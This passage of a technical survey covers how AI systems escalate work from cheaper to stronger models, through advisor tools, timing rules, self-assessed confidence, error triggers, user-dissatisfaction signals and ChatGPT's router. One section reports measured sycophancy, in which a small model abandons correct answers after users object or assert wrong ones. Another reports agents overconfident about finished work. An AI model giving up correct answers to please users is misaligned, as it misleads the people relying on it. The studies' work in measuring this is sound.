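The evidence is broader than Cisco's, which comes from one pair of small open models and one maths dataset, but it still covers only one pool of eight models and answers that are simply right or wrong. It is also a poor guide to adding a person or a model with a search tool as the last stage, because neither paper tested these and they may succeed on questions that every model in the pool gets wrong.

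## Anthropic's advisor tool, which lets a working model ask a stronger one

The cascades described so far escalate a whole question, usually after the small model has finished its answer. That suits short questions better than long tasks such as fixing a bug in a large program. In a long task, the model works as an agent that reads files, runs commands and acts on the results, often for dozens of steps, and it may need help with only one or two of them. In April 2026, Anthropic released a tool that lets an agent consult a stronger model partway through a task and then carry on. The announcement, *The advisor strategy* (2026), calls the working model the executor and the stronger one the advisor.

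### One coding task from start to finish

Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation uses the example of a worker pool, a program that processes several jobs at once. The program must also shut down gracefully, finishing the jobs in progress before it stops. Claude Sonnet 5 does the work, and a Claude Opus model advises it.

Sonnet calls the advisor as it would call web search or any other tool, but it chooses only when to call and doesn't write a question. Anthropic's servers then send Opus the whole conversation, including the request, Sonnet's text so far and the result of every command. Opus can't run commands or edit files. It writes a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long, and only that text goes back to Sonnet. In the example, Opus writes that the shutdown is the tricky part and recommends closing the channel that brings in new jobs before waiting for the workers to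 finish. Sonnet then writes the program.

The documentation's example ends there, but a harder task might need more advice. Suppose the program keeps freezing when Sonnet tests it. Sonnet calls Opus again, and Opus sees from the test output that one worker never receives the signal to stop. Sonnet fixes this and the tests pass. It then saves the program and calls Opus a last time before declaring the task complete. Opus points out that a job could crash during the shutdown, so Sonnet handles that case and finishes.

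Sonnet has written all the code, and the operator has paid Opus's prices only to have it read the conversation three times and write three short replies. In a cascade, Opus would have written the program itself. Having Opus read the conversation can still become expensive, because the conversation is longer at every call.

### What the advisor added

Anthropic first tested the tool on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems in nine languages. Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. But according to the footnotes, Sonnet alone could reason at length before acting, while the run with the advisor had this reasoning switched off and used a special prompt for coding. Some of the saving may therefore have come from switching off the reasoning.

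The BrowseComp result is a cleaner comparison because reasoning was off in every run. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an Opus advisor. The pair cost more than Haiku alone but 85% less than Sonnet alone. The pair's score was 29% lower than Sonnet's, which implies that Sonnet scored about 58%.

In later results with newer models, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor came within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test, at 63% of the price, according to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* puts the pair at about 92% of Fable's performance, with roughly one advisor call per task. These figures compare the pair with Fable alone, so they don't show how much the advice improved Sonnet 5's performance.

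Anthropic notes that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. Its guide for the coding program Claude Code, *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, still suggests pairing Opus with Opus when an independent check matters more than cost. That check may not be very independent, because models tend to accept wrong solutions from models that resemble them, as discussed in earlier sections.

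### What triggers the call

The guide describes the timing of calls as "model-driven rather than rule-based". In practice, Anthropic also gives the model instructions about when to call. The prompt it recommends for coding lists these moments:

| When to call the advisor | What triggers the call |
|---|---|
| Before writing anything or committing to an approach | A schedule |
| When errors keep recurring | A visible failure |
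| When the results don't fit, or a change of approach seems necessary | The model's own judgement |
| Before declaring the task complete | A schedule |

An executor that followed this prompt would call the advisor at the start and end of every long task, including tasks it could have done alone. Sonnet had this prompt in the SWE-bench Multilingual test, so its gain doesn't show that it knew when it needed help. Haiku didn't have the prompt on BrowseComp, but the tool's built-in description also encourages a call near the start of complex tasks.

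Anthropic's own experiments suggest that Haiku 4.5 is a poor judge of when it needs help with code. A short reminder, sent if Haiku had not called the advisor by its second turn, raised the share of tasks it completed by about 7 percentage points. A stricter prompt raised it by about 7.5 points. That prompt required a call before the first change to any file, even a one-line change, and described the rule as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". Without these prompts, Haiku must have been skipping calls that would have helped.

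However, more calls do not always improve results. The stricter prompt lowered Haiku's score by about 4 points on questions that required browsing. The reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's results. On tasks where the executor would normally have made its first call at turn 7 or later, an early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic suggests that the advisor has little to read so early, and that the early call can replace a better-timed one. A model's own timing can therefore work better than a badly timed reminder, perhaps only because the model has gathered more information by then.

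### Comparing the model's timing with chance

A researcher could test whether a model knows when it needs help by letting it choose when to call an advisor, then repeating the same tasks with the same number of calls at random points. If the model's own calls helped more, its timing would be better than chance. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) came close to this test, with Gemini 3 Flash as the executor and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the advisor. The executor could consult the advisor up to four times per task, before each new instruction, when progress stalled, or just before it delivered its work.

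They compared several rules for when to call the advisor, including one based on Anthropic's recommendations and one they trained, called ARIA. The table shows the share of tasks solved in software repair (SWE-bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench) and customer service (τ²-bench). The number of calls and the costs are for SWE-bench.

| Who or what decides | Calls per task | Cost | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
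|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor (Flash alone) | 0 | $11.48 | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| First opportunity only | At most 1 | $10.90 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% |
| Random | 2.53 | $17.33 | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| The model itself | 0.41 | $15.77 | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| Rules based on Anthropic's advice | 2.75 | $21.50 | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| ARIA | 2.78 | $22.09 | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
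| Pro does everything | None | $45.90 | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

On SWE-bench, the random calls, the fixed rules and ARIA used similar numbers of calls but solved 28%, 41% and 48% of the tasks respectively, so the timing of calls matters a great deal. ARIA's lead over the fixed rules is less certain, because it amounts to only 10 of 150 attempts and did not appear on Terminal-Bench.

Sowietzki and colleagues conclude that ARIA outperforms self-assessment, and ARIA did solve more tasks on all three tests. When the model decided for itself, it called the stronger model rarely and late, with 77% of its SWE-bench calls in the final third of the task. It seems to have chosen good moments to call, but far too few of them. It solved slightly more SWE-bench tasks than the random rule with about a sixth as many calls, and the pattern was much the same on the other two tests. It also did better than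 a single call at the first opportunity.

This is still not proof, because the researchers matched the number of random calls to the number ARIA made, not the number the model made. The first few calls may help more than later ones. The advice also reached the agent by a different route when the model chose to call, which could have affected how well the agent used it.

ARIA ignores the model's confidence. It sorts every possible moment for a call into one of 24 situations, based on how far the task has got, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the advisor has already helped. During about 150 practice runs, it learns which situations make a call worthwhile by scoring each run as

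score = 1 if the task succeeds (otherwise 0) − charge per call × number of calls

Each call on SWE-bench carried a penalty of about 0.03, so it had to raise the chance of success by about three percentage points to be worthwhile. ARIA learned to make more than half of its SWE-bench calls just before delivery, while in customer service it made 82% of its calls in the later part of the work, before delivery, so no single schedule would suit both.

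An operator can also pay for more advice without improving when the agent asks for it. When the researchers raised the limit to ten calls and had the agent call at every opportunity, it solved 54.7% of the SWE-bench tasks for about $28, which is nearly as efficient as ARIA by the paper's measure. Escalating whole tasks was much less efficient. A version of AutoMix solved 52.0% but cost $59.68, more than using Pro for everything, because it had to complete a task with Flash before it could decide to start again with Pro.

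The executor also has to use the advice. In 58% of ARIA's failures on SWE-bench, the main cause was that Flash received relevant advice and did not act on it. This was never the main cause when the model decided for itself when to call the advisor, but it made so few calls that it had less advice to act on.

### Whether agents can predict their own success

A model that asks for help when it doubts itself needs some idea of whether its current attempt will work. This is hard to predict even for short tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python problems before attempting it. All overestimated their success, although most could tell easier problems from harder ones better than chance.

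*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested longer work on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after it finished. This copy could read the files but not run the tests.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC a quarter through | AUROC halfway | AUROC three quarters through | AUROC afterwards |
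|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident about finished work, and their estimates barely separated successes from failures. With so few successes, the AUROCs are uncertain by more than 0.1 in either direction, so the differences between columns mean little.

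The estimates made during the work are the most relevant to the advisor tool. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. A trigger based on falling confidence would have escalated nearly all the tasks. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the result gives little reason to rely on a model's doubt mid-task.

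When the researchers asked the models to find bugs in finished work before giving the estimate, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, although neither rise was statistically significant. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad work, so they distinguished the two no better than before.

Training may do more to improve self-assessment. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model state its confidence at every step of text-based household tasks, text games and simulated shopping. The training used the Brier score to reward confidence that matched the outcome of the whole attempt. On recorded attempts, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on the household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 on the games and from 0.46 to 0.85 on the shopping.

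Part of this improvement needs no self-knowledge. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, and outperformed the trained model on the household tasks and the games. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two factors, the trained model still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81. In live household tasks, it could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. The training therefore seems more useful for choosing a model at the start than for deciding when to call for help later.

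### Bayesian self-escalation

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proposes a more formal rule for escalating during the work. The small model doesn't ask for advice and continue. It hands the question over for good, along with the work done so far. While the small model writes, a separate calculation keeps updating B, the estimated chance that its finished answer will be right. The system compares the expected costs of the two choices:

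cost of continuing = (T − t) × κ + (1 − B) × L

cost of escalating = γ + (1 − q) × L

Here T is the total number of steps, t is the number taken so far, κ is the cost of one step, L is the cost of a wrong answer, γ is the cost of escalating, and q is the chance that the larger model is right. Escalation is cheaper when

B < q − γ/L + (T − t) × κ/L

In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15, L is 1 and κ is 0.002. At the last step, the system should escalate if B is below 75%. After the first of 40 steps, the threshold is 82.8%, because escalating then also saves the cost of the remaining steps.

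The signals come from the token probabilities and include the probability of the chosen token, its lead over the second most likely token, and the entropy across all possible tokens. The system first learns from marked examples how common each value is in right and wrong answers, because none of these signals is a chance of success. Suppose B starts at 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the next value is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, the odds halve to 0.75 to 1 and B falls to about 43%.

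The simple threshold ignores the option of waiting for more evidence. In the simulation, B started at 60%, already below the first threshold, so the rule escalated 62% of questions after one token. Shaikh also gives a better rule, which works backwards from the last step to calculate the value of another reading. It escalated 40% of questions and got 96.0% right at a cost of 0.111 per question, compared with 93.4% at 0.129 for the simple rule.

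The signals behind these results came from a program, not a language model. It drew them from two known distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, so the method's assumptions held by design. Shaikh also simulated confident mistakes by giving some wrong answers the signals of right ones. When 30% of the wrong answers had these signals, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37% even though more mistakes were going undetected.

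The one test with real models used 257 short Python problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved 62.3% of them, and the 7-billion-parameter version solved 80.9%. The system escalated as soon as the estimated chance of success fell below 50%, on average 29% of the way through the answer. It escalated 37% of the problems and reached 74.7% accuracy. Escalating the same share at random would have given about 69%.

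A system that waited for complete answers before escalating generated 43% more tokens than the early-stopping system to reach about the same accuracy. However, the estimate was less reliable early in an answer, with its AUROC rising from 0.51 at the start to 0.76 at the end. Shaikh reports that the early-stopping system used no more tokens than the small model alone, but this counts tokens from both models equally. A token from the larger model takes nearly five times as much computation, so the system probably used closer to twice the computation of the small model.

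This test used one fixed threshold and a simpler way of estimating B. The rule that calculates the value of waiting has been tried only in simulation, and neither version has been tested on the long tasks Anthropic built the advisor tool for. The method works only with models that expose token probabilities as they write.

### Failed tests and repeated errors

Other systems watch how the agent's work is going instead of estimating confidence. Khalil's *Auto-Router* describes such a rule in LiteLLM, software that passes requests to different models. With the suggested settings, the rule looks at the agent's last six tool calls and moves the task to a stronger model if the newest call has been repeated, or has failed, at least three times. An agent that made the same mistake three times and then tried something else stays with the cheaper model. A task that was moved returns to the cheaper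 model once it no longer looks stuck. Khalil gives no measurements of how well this works.

Failed tests can also trigger escalation. Shivam's *AI agents are changing how companies choose* describes NVIDIA's Switchyard, a router that can react to tool results and errors. A smaller model might change some code and run the tests, and the system would call a stronger model only if they failed. In NVIDIA's internal benchmarks, Switchyard matched the accuracy of leading models at about a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 alone. But Shivam warns that if the smaller model fails several times before the system escalates, the extra calls can use up the saving.

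These triggers still work when the model is overconfident, and they don't need access to its probabilities. But many failures produce no error message. In one case from Kaddour and colleagues, an agent added a missing identifier to a list of fields, and a reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to look for problems gave it only 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out. The change was wrong. Customer service is even harder for these triggers, because an agent can follow the wrong procedure without any tool reporting an error.

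A coding agent therefore probably needs both an error counter, to detect when it is stuck, and a fixed call to the advisor before it delivers its work, to catch mistakes that produce no error. It can make further calls when it has doubts. Passing tests that the agent wrote itself is not a good reason to skip the final call, because the tests may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task. Anthropic's recommended prompt includes a warning that if the agent's own test passes but the advisor objects, the test may not check for the problem the advisor raised.

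## What user dissatisfaction in chat logs reveals about bad answers

When a model is confident in a wrong answer and no error message appears, the user may be the only one who notices. A complaint costs the operator almost nothing to collect, but it may be about something a stronger model would handle no better.

### Signs that a user is unhappy

Voice assistants used these signs before today's chatbots. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the ones available to Amazon's Alexa. A dissatisfied user may cancel a request, interrupt the reply, leave before finishing, express frustration, rephrase the request, or begin the next one with "no" or "I said". The paper also lists signs from the system, including slow responses and low confidence scores, and suggests combining them with the user's behaviour.

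Park and colleagues used dissatisfaction to retrain the assistant rather than to trigger escalation. If a user disliked the response, rephrased the request and then seemed satisfied, the system treated its interpretation of the second request as the right one for the first. In 2,000 side-by-side comparisons, the retrained version interpreted 367 requests better than the old one and 196 worse.

Chatbots give off similar signs, and each of them can mislead.

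| Sign | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating | A thumbs-down | Few users rate anything |
| Rephrasing | The same question in simpler words | The user may have changed their mind about what to ask |
| Correction | "No, the meeting is on Tuesday" | The user may be wrong |
| Swearing | "This sucks" | The user may be angry at something else |
| Abandonment | The user stops replying | Satisfied users also leave |

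Switching to another model is another sign of dissatisfaction, and OpenAI has used it to train ChatGPT's router. Ratings are the clearest sign but the rarest. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit feedback, and that those who do often hold extreme opinions. Of the ChatGPT conversations it covers, 12% contained a message showing dissatisfaction and 5% contained one showing satisfaction, so a lack of feedback is weak evidence that an answer was good.

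A detector of user dissatisfaction can be simple. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code from its coding assistant, Claude Code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, one part of the code appears to search users' messages for profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating", and to record that the user was negative. It matches text against a list of patterns, which takes almost no computation.

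Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, told the magazine that the signal doesn't affect the model's responses and only tracks whether users' frustration rises or falls between releases. The discovery did not show that swearing at Claude Code triggers a switch to a stronger model. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that comes closer to an escalation trigger. A language model reads an agent's past conversations and looks for corrections, repetition, negative language and failed tool calls. If its confidence that the user was dissatisfied is high enough, it passes the conversation to a second agent, which looks for the cause. The system then proposes a repair to the original agent's instructions or reference documents, so it helps later users but not the dissatisfied one.

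Emotional language is a poor guide to whether an answer failed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes rules for labelling conversations with coding agents. If a user asks for a login page with a "remember me" option, gets it, and then asks for automatic login instead, the rules label this neutral because the agent did what it was told. If the user pastes in an error message from the agent's code, the rules label it negative, even though it contains no emotion. A search for swear words would miss that message, which is probably the most useful of these signs.

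### How well software can detect dissatisfaction

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could tell from a ChatGPT user's next message that a reply had dissatisfied them. The users themselves had marked the unsatisfactory replies. The test used 824 messages from 107 English conversations, and 17.8% of the messages followed a marked reply.

They measured performance by average precision, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that came from dissatisfied users, and recall is the share of messages from dissatisfied users that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall but usually lowers precision, so the measure averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random flagging scores 17.8%, the share of messages in the data that came from dissatisfied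 users.

The next table gives the average precision of three detectors. BERT-small is a small language model trained on the labelled messages. GPT-5.1 had only a prompt with two examples. The outlier detector flags messages that differ from the rest.

| What the detector reads | BERT-small | GPT-5.1 | Outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's next message | 33.1% | 26.1% | 20.0% |
| ChatGPT's reply only | 32.0% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
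| Reply and next message | 33.0% | 20.7% | 27.5% |
| User's previous and next messages | 33.2% | 26.0% | 32.8% |

The best score, about 33%, is well above chance but too low for a detector to trigger escalation on its own. Suppose a detector has 33% precision at the threshold where it catches half of the messages from dissatisfied users. Out of 1,000 messages, it would flag about 270. Only 89 of these would come from dissatisfied users, and it would miss another 89.

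BERT-small did almost as well when it read only ChatGPT's reply, before the user had reacted. Some kinds of reply may disappoint people more often, in which case a system could predict part of the dissatisfaction before sending the answer. The evidence is thin, though, because the score varied a lot between random splits of the data. Messages from the same conversation could also appear in both the training and test data, which may have raised the trained models' scores.

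The examples show why dissatisfaction is hard to detect. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, then "5 more" after getting them. That user was dissatisfied, but the message could equally have come from someone enjoying the list. Another user pasted in a line of code after a programming answer, and GPT-5.1 mistook the change of subject for dissatisfaction. Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped the outlier detector in English but not in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, where the data included only 6 to 26 conversations per language.

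Dissatisfaction is easier to find when users put it into words. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked expert annotators to read 50 ChatGPT conversations and mark the messages that showed dissatisfaction. GPT-4 found 48.4% of those messages, and 83.3% of the messages it flagged were ones the annotators had marked. The annotators themselves agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54. They could also mark only what was visible in the text, whereas Saito's users also reported disappointment they had never expressed.

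How common dissatisfaction seems to be also depends on what counts as a sign of it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied sessions with coding agents that programmers had agreed to share. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. But when a language model rated the success of whole sessions across all the agents studied, it gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100. Much of the pushback was probably ordinary steering, and a system that escalated every time a user pushed back would send almost half of its turns to the stronger model.

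The agents seldom raised doubts themselves. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and Baumann and colleagues report that users usually discovered errors only by inspecting the output. A complaint therefore depends on a user checking the work and being able to recognise a mistake.

### What users complain about

The annotators in the WildFeedback study also recorded why each user was dissatisfied.

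| Reason | Share of dissatisfaction |
|---|---|
| Asked for a revision, or kept asking similar questions | 50.36% |
| Pointed out a factual error | 18.55% |
| Expressed frustration or annoyance | 9.64% |
| Wanted a different style | 6.99% |
| Wanted more detail | 5.54% |
| Expected something the model could not do | 4.82% |
| Felt ignored | 3.86% |
| Did not respond to the model's questions | 0.24% |

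The share of factual errors was 20.32% in GPT-4o's labels, close to the human figure. But both figures include only errors that users noticed and mentioned. Some of the revision requests may have followed a factual mistake that the user did not describe.

Self-assessment mostly estimates whether an answer is correct, so it directly addresses less than a fifth of these complaints.

But many of the other complaints don't need a stronger model. In the Saito data, one user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and answered ChatGPT's attempt with "SHORTER". The model that wrote the first version can presumably shorten it. Escalation makes more sense when a user reports a false statement or a program that doesn't run, because the first model may lack the knowledge or skill to fix it.

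A complaint may also reveal a preference that no model could have guessed. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions that it should be vegan. They used a language model to classify whether each complaint in a set of real conversations would apply to anyone asking the same question. It classified 47.9% of the complaints as applying to anyone, and a human checker agreed with 86% of the classifications in a sample.

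Sorting complaints by cause before escalating could therefore save a good deal of money, but it won't always be possible because users explain their complaints so briefly. *Feedback by Design* (2026) notes that most of the usable feedback in chat logs comes from short retries and terse follow-ups.

### Whether a complaint shows that a stronger model would help

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran a rough test in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using 1,000 turns in which the user had complained about the reply and 1,000 random turns, all from a website where people compare chatbots. Vicuna 13B, an early open model, took part in just over half of the conversations. GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, then answered each request twice, once using only the original request and once also using the old reply and the complaint. A reward model compared the results.

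| Comparison | First answer wins (judge sees only the request) | First answer wins (judge also sees the complaint) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer against original, random turns | 88% | Not tested |
| Fresh answer against original, complained-about turns | 86% | 81% |
| Informed answer against original | 61% | 89% |
| Informed answer against fresh answer | 19% | 48% |
| Informed answer against the original model's second attempt | 81% | 81% |

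The stronger model's fresh answers won slightly less often on the turns users complained about than on the random ones. On this evidence, an operator would do no better by escalating after complaints than by escalating at random.

However, the test was not very sensitive. GPT-4o mini was so much better than the older models that it won almost everywhere, which left little room for its win rate to differ between turns with complaints and random turns. A win rate also counts slightly improving a good answer the same as fixing a useless one. And the random turns included some complaints, because the researchers had not filtered them out.

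When the judge saw the complaint, the fresh answer's win rate fell from 86% to 81%, presumably because some fresh answers repeated what the user had disliked. The informed answer, which took the complaint into account, won 89% of the time. An escalation that passes on only the original question may therefore repeat the mistake. But this advantage did not appear in a second set of conversations, and when the two GPT-4o mini answers were compared directly, the informed one won only 48% of the time.

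That last result is odd, since the informed answer was written with more information about what the user wanted, and the reward model had that information too. Either the complaints were not much use, or the reward model was bad at judging whether an answer had addressed them. It predicts what people like in general, which may not be what this user wanted. Liu and colleagues also gave it the request and the complaint without the reply that prompted the complaint, so it had little context for interpreting a remark such as "that's not what I meant."

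Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response to this study, and they blame the judge. They planted errors in good answers, such as by removing a condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. Qwen3-8B and the stronger Gemini 3 Flash then tried to improve the answers, with or without a simulated complaint about the error. The researchers ran the same test on real conversations with real complaints.

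| Model revising the answer | Planted errors fixed | Real complaints resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without the complaint | 42.7% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B with the complaint | 77.9% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash without the complaint | 86.3% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the complaint | 95.6% | 89% |

The complaint helped both models, the smaller one more, but the stronger model fixed more problems without the complaint than the smaller one did with it. The stronger model did best when it was given the complaint, so an operator who escalates after a complaint should normally include it. The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors, because a language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed poorly with a human's on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors).

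Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the other revision did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two answers without seeing the complaint. On real conversations, it chose the fixed answer in 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had revised the answers and 54% when Qwen had. On planted errors, where the measurement is more trustworthy, it did so in 55% of cases for Flash and 81% for Qwen.

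A judge this weak could easily have missed improvements in the earlier study too. The 86% and 88% are therefore weak evidence of whether users' complaints identify the answers that most need a stronger model. A better test would use current models and ask the users, or human experts, whether escalation solved the problem.

### When the user is wrong

A complaint can also lead a sycophantic model to give up a right answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) measured how often this happens. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and Tran then continued each conversation with one of several follow-up messages.

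| User's next message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees and asks again | 2 | 8 |
| Says only that the answer seems wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States a wrong answer without criticising | 1 | 77 |
| Says the model is wrong and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |
| Says the model is wrong and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |

After a bare objection, the model abandoned well over half of its right answers and corrected few of its wrong ones. It corrected many wrong answers only when the user supplied the right one, and Tran attributes at least 80% of the 15 losses in that row to flaws in the automatic marking. Susceptibility varied widely between models. When the user insisted on a wrong answer, Phi-4 abandoned 8 right answers across the 200 questions and Llama 3 8B abandoned 56.

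Letting the small model handle the complaint alone is therefore risky, and it is unlikely to help when the model was wrong. Asking again corrected only 2 of the 81 wrong answers by the fifth turn, and starting a new chat corrected none. Giving the model a retrieved sentence that contained the answer corrected about two thirds, so for missing facts a search tool may be a good alternative to a larger model.

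Tran also tracked P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true. It changed by less than one percentage point on average when the user asked again or agreed, but fell by an average of 26 points when the user contradicted the model with a wrong answer. In cases where the model dropped a right answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 85 points. P(True) refers to the current answer, so in those cases the model had adopted the user's answer and then rated it as almost certainly false.

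After this kind of contradiction, P(True) still ranked right answers above wrong ones as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.85. The AUROC for token probability fell from 0.85 to 0.63, while the AUROC for stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73, still below P(True). A system could therefore compute P(True) again after the model changes its answer, and escalate if the new answer scores much lower than the old one. These results come from one small model and 195 trivia questions, so an operator would have to test the idea on other models first.

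When someone asks the same question three times, something has probably gone wrong, but a P(True) score that ignores repetition doesn't reflect it. The operator has to count the repetitions separately.

If a model changes a correct answer to agree with a mistaken user, the user stops complaining, and a trigger based on dissatisfaction misses the new error. If the model keeps its answer, the user may go on complaining even though the answer is correct. For factual disputes, it seems safest to have the stronger model answer the original question before it sees the user's claim, and then consider the objection. For requests about length, style or missing detail, the stronger model needs to see the complaint from the start.

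### Combining the two signals

Suppose a small model gets 20% of its answers wrong (all figures here are invented). A self-check flags 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. Users complain after 25% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Within each group, flagged and unflagged answers draw complaints at the same rate. A thousand answers then divide as follows.

| Signals | Wrong answers | Right answers | Chance of error |
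|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 646 | 8% |
| Complaint only | 20 | 34 | 37% |
| Flag only | 90 | 114 | 44% |
| Both | 30 | 6 | 83% |

The bottom row follows from multiplying odds. Before any signal, the odds of an error are 1 to 4. A flag is four times as common on wrong answers as on right ones, and a complaint is five times as common. Multiplying 1/4 by 4 and then by 5 gives odds of 5 to 1, or an 83% chance of error.

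The self-check result is available as soon as the small model finishes, but users can complain only after they see the answer. Half of all flagged answers are wrong, and in the example from the first section, escalation was worthwhile whenever the chance of error was above 35%. With that threshold, the system would send every flagged answer to the large model before the user saw it, so the bottom row would never occur. Complaints would matter only for unflagged answers, where they raise the chance of error from 11% to 37%, just enough to justify escalation.

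Combining the self-check with user complaints is more useful when escalation is expensive, for instance when it means asking a person. If escalation is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 60%, neither signal is enough alone. The system could return flagged answers, perhaps with a warning, and bring in a person if the user then complains. It would have to store the self-check result with each answer.

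The assumption of independence is probably too generous. Fluent, plausible wrong answers with no visible contradiction are likely to convince both the model and a user who doesn't know the subject. Suppose half of the 200 wrong answers are of this kind, and the self-check flags 30% of them while users complain about 5%. For the other half, which contain obvious mistakes, the figures are 90% and 45%. The overall rates are still 60% and 25%, but the table changes.

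| Signals | Wrong answers | Right answers | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 646 | 10% |
| Complaint only | 8 | 34 | 19% |
| Flag only | 78 | 114 | 41% |
| Both | 42 | 6 | 88% |

The two signals now overlap more because they catch the same obvious mistakes. Errors that neither signal catches rise from 60 to 72, and about nine in ten of those are fluent. The value of a complaint about an unflagged answer falls by half to 19%, which no longer justifies a call to the large model. An operator who measured each signal separately would see no difference between the two tables.

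The only way to find out which table applies is to grade a random sample of answers from all four groups, including the large one with neither signal. The result probably depends on what users can check. Someone asking about an unfamiliar medical condition can judge little except how convincing the answer sounds, which is close to what the self-check measures. A programmer who runs the code and pastes in the error message is providing evidence that the model did not have when it wrote the answer, so that complaint deserves a lot of weight even if the self-check found nothing wrong.

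## ChatGPT's router and its use of user behaviour

Researchers usually study user dissatisfaction in past conversations, but OpenAI has used evidence from users in a live product, ChatGPT's router, which it launched with GPT-5 in August 2025. The router chose between a fast model, which answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. The two models replaced five older ones, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3.

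### How the router chose a model

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". All of these are available before either model answers, so the system was a router and not a cascade. OpenAI did not say that the fast model assessed its own finished answers or escalated those it rated as doubtful.

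OpenAI tested a form of self-assessment in the reasoning model. When it removed the images from a set of questions about images, GPT-5 still gave confident answers 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for o3. But OpenAI presented this as an issue of honesty towards users and did not link it to the router.

OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. User behaviour could affect the choice of model immediately or much later. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to compare two loans, and the fast model gets the total wrong. If the user replies "think hard about this and check the total", the router can send that message to the reasoning model at once. If the user instead picks the reasoning model from the menu, the router isn't involved in the new answer. That switch can affect routing only after OpenAI trains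 the router on many such records. The router might then send other people's loan questions straight to the reasoning model.

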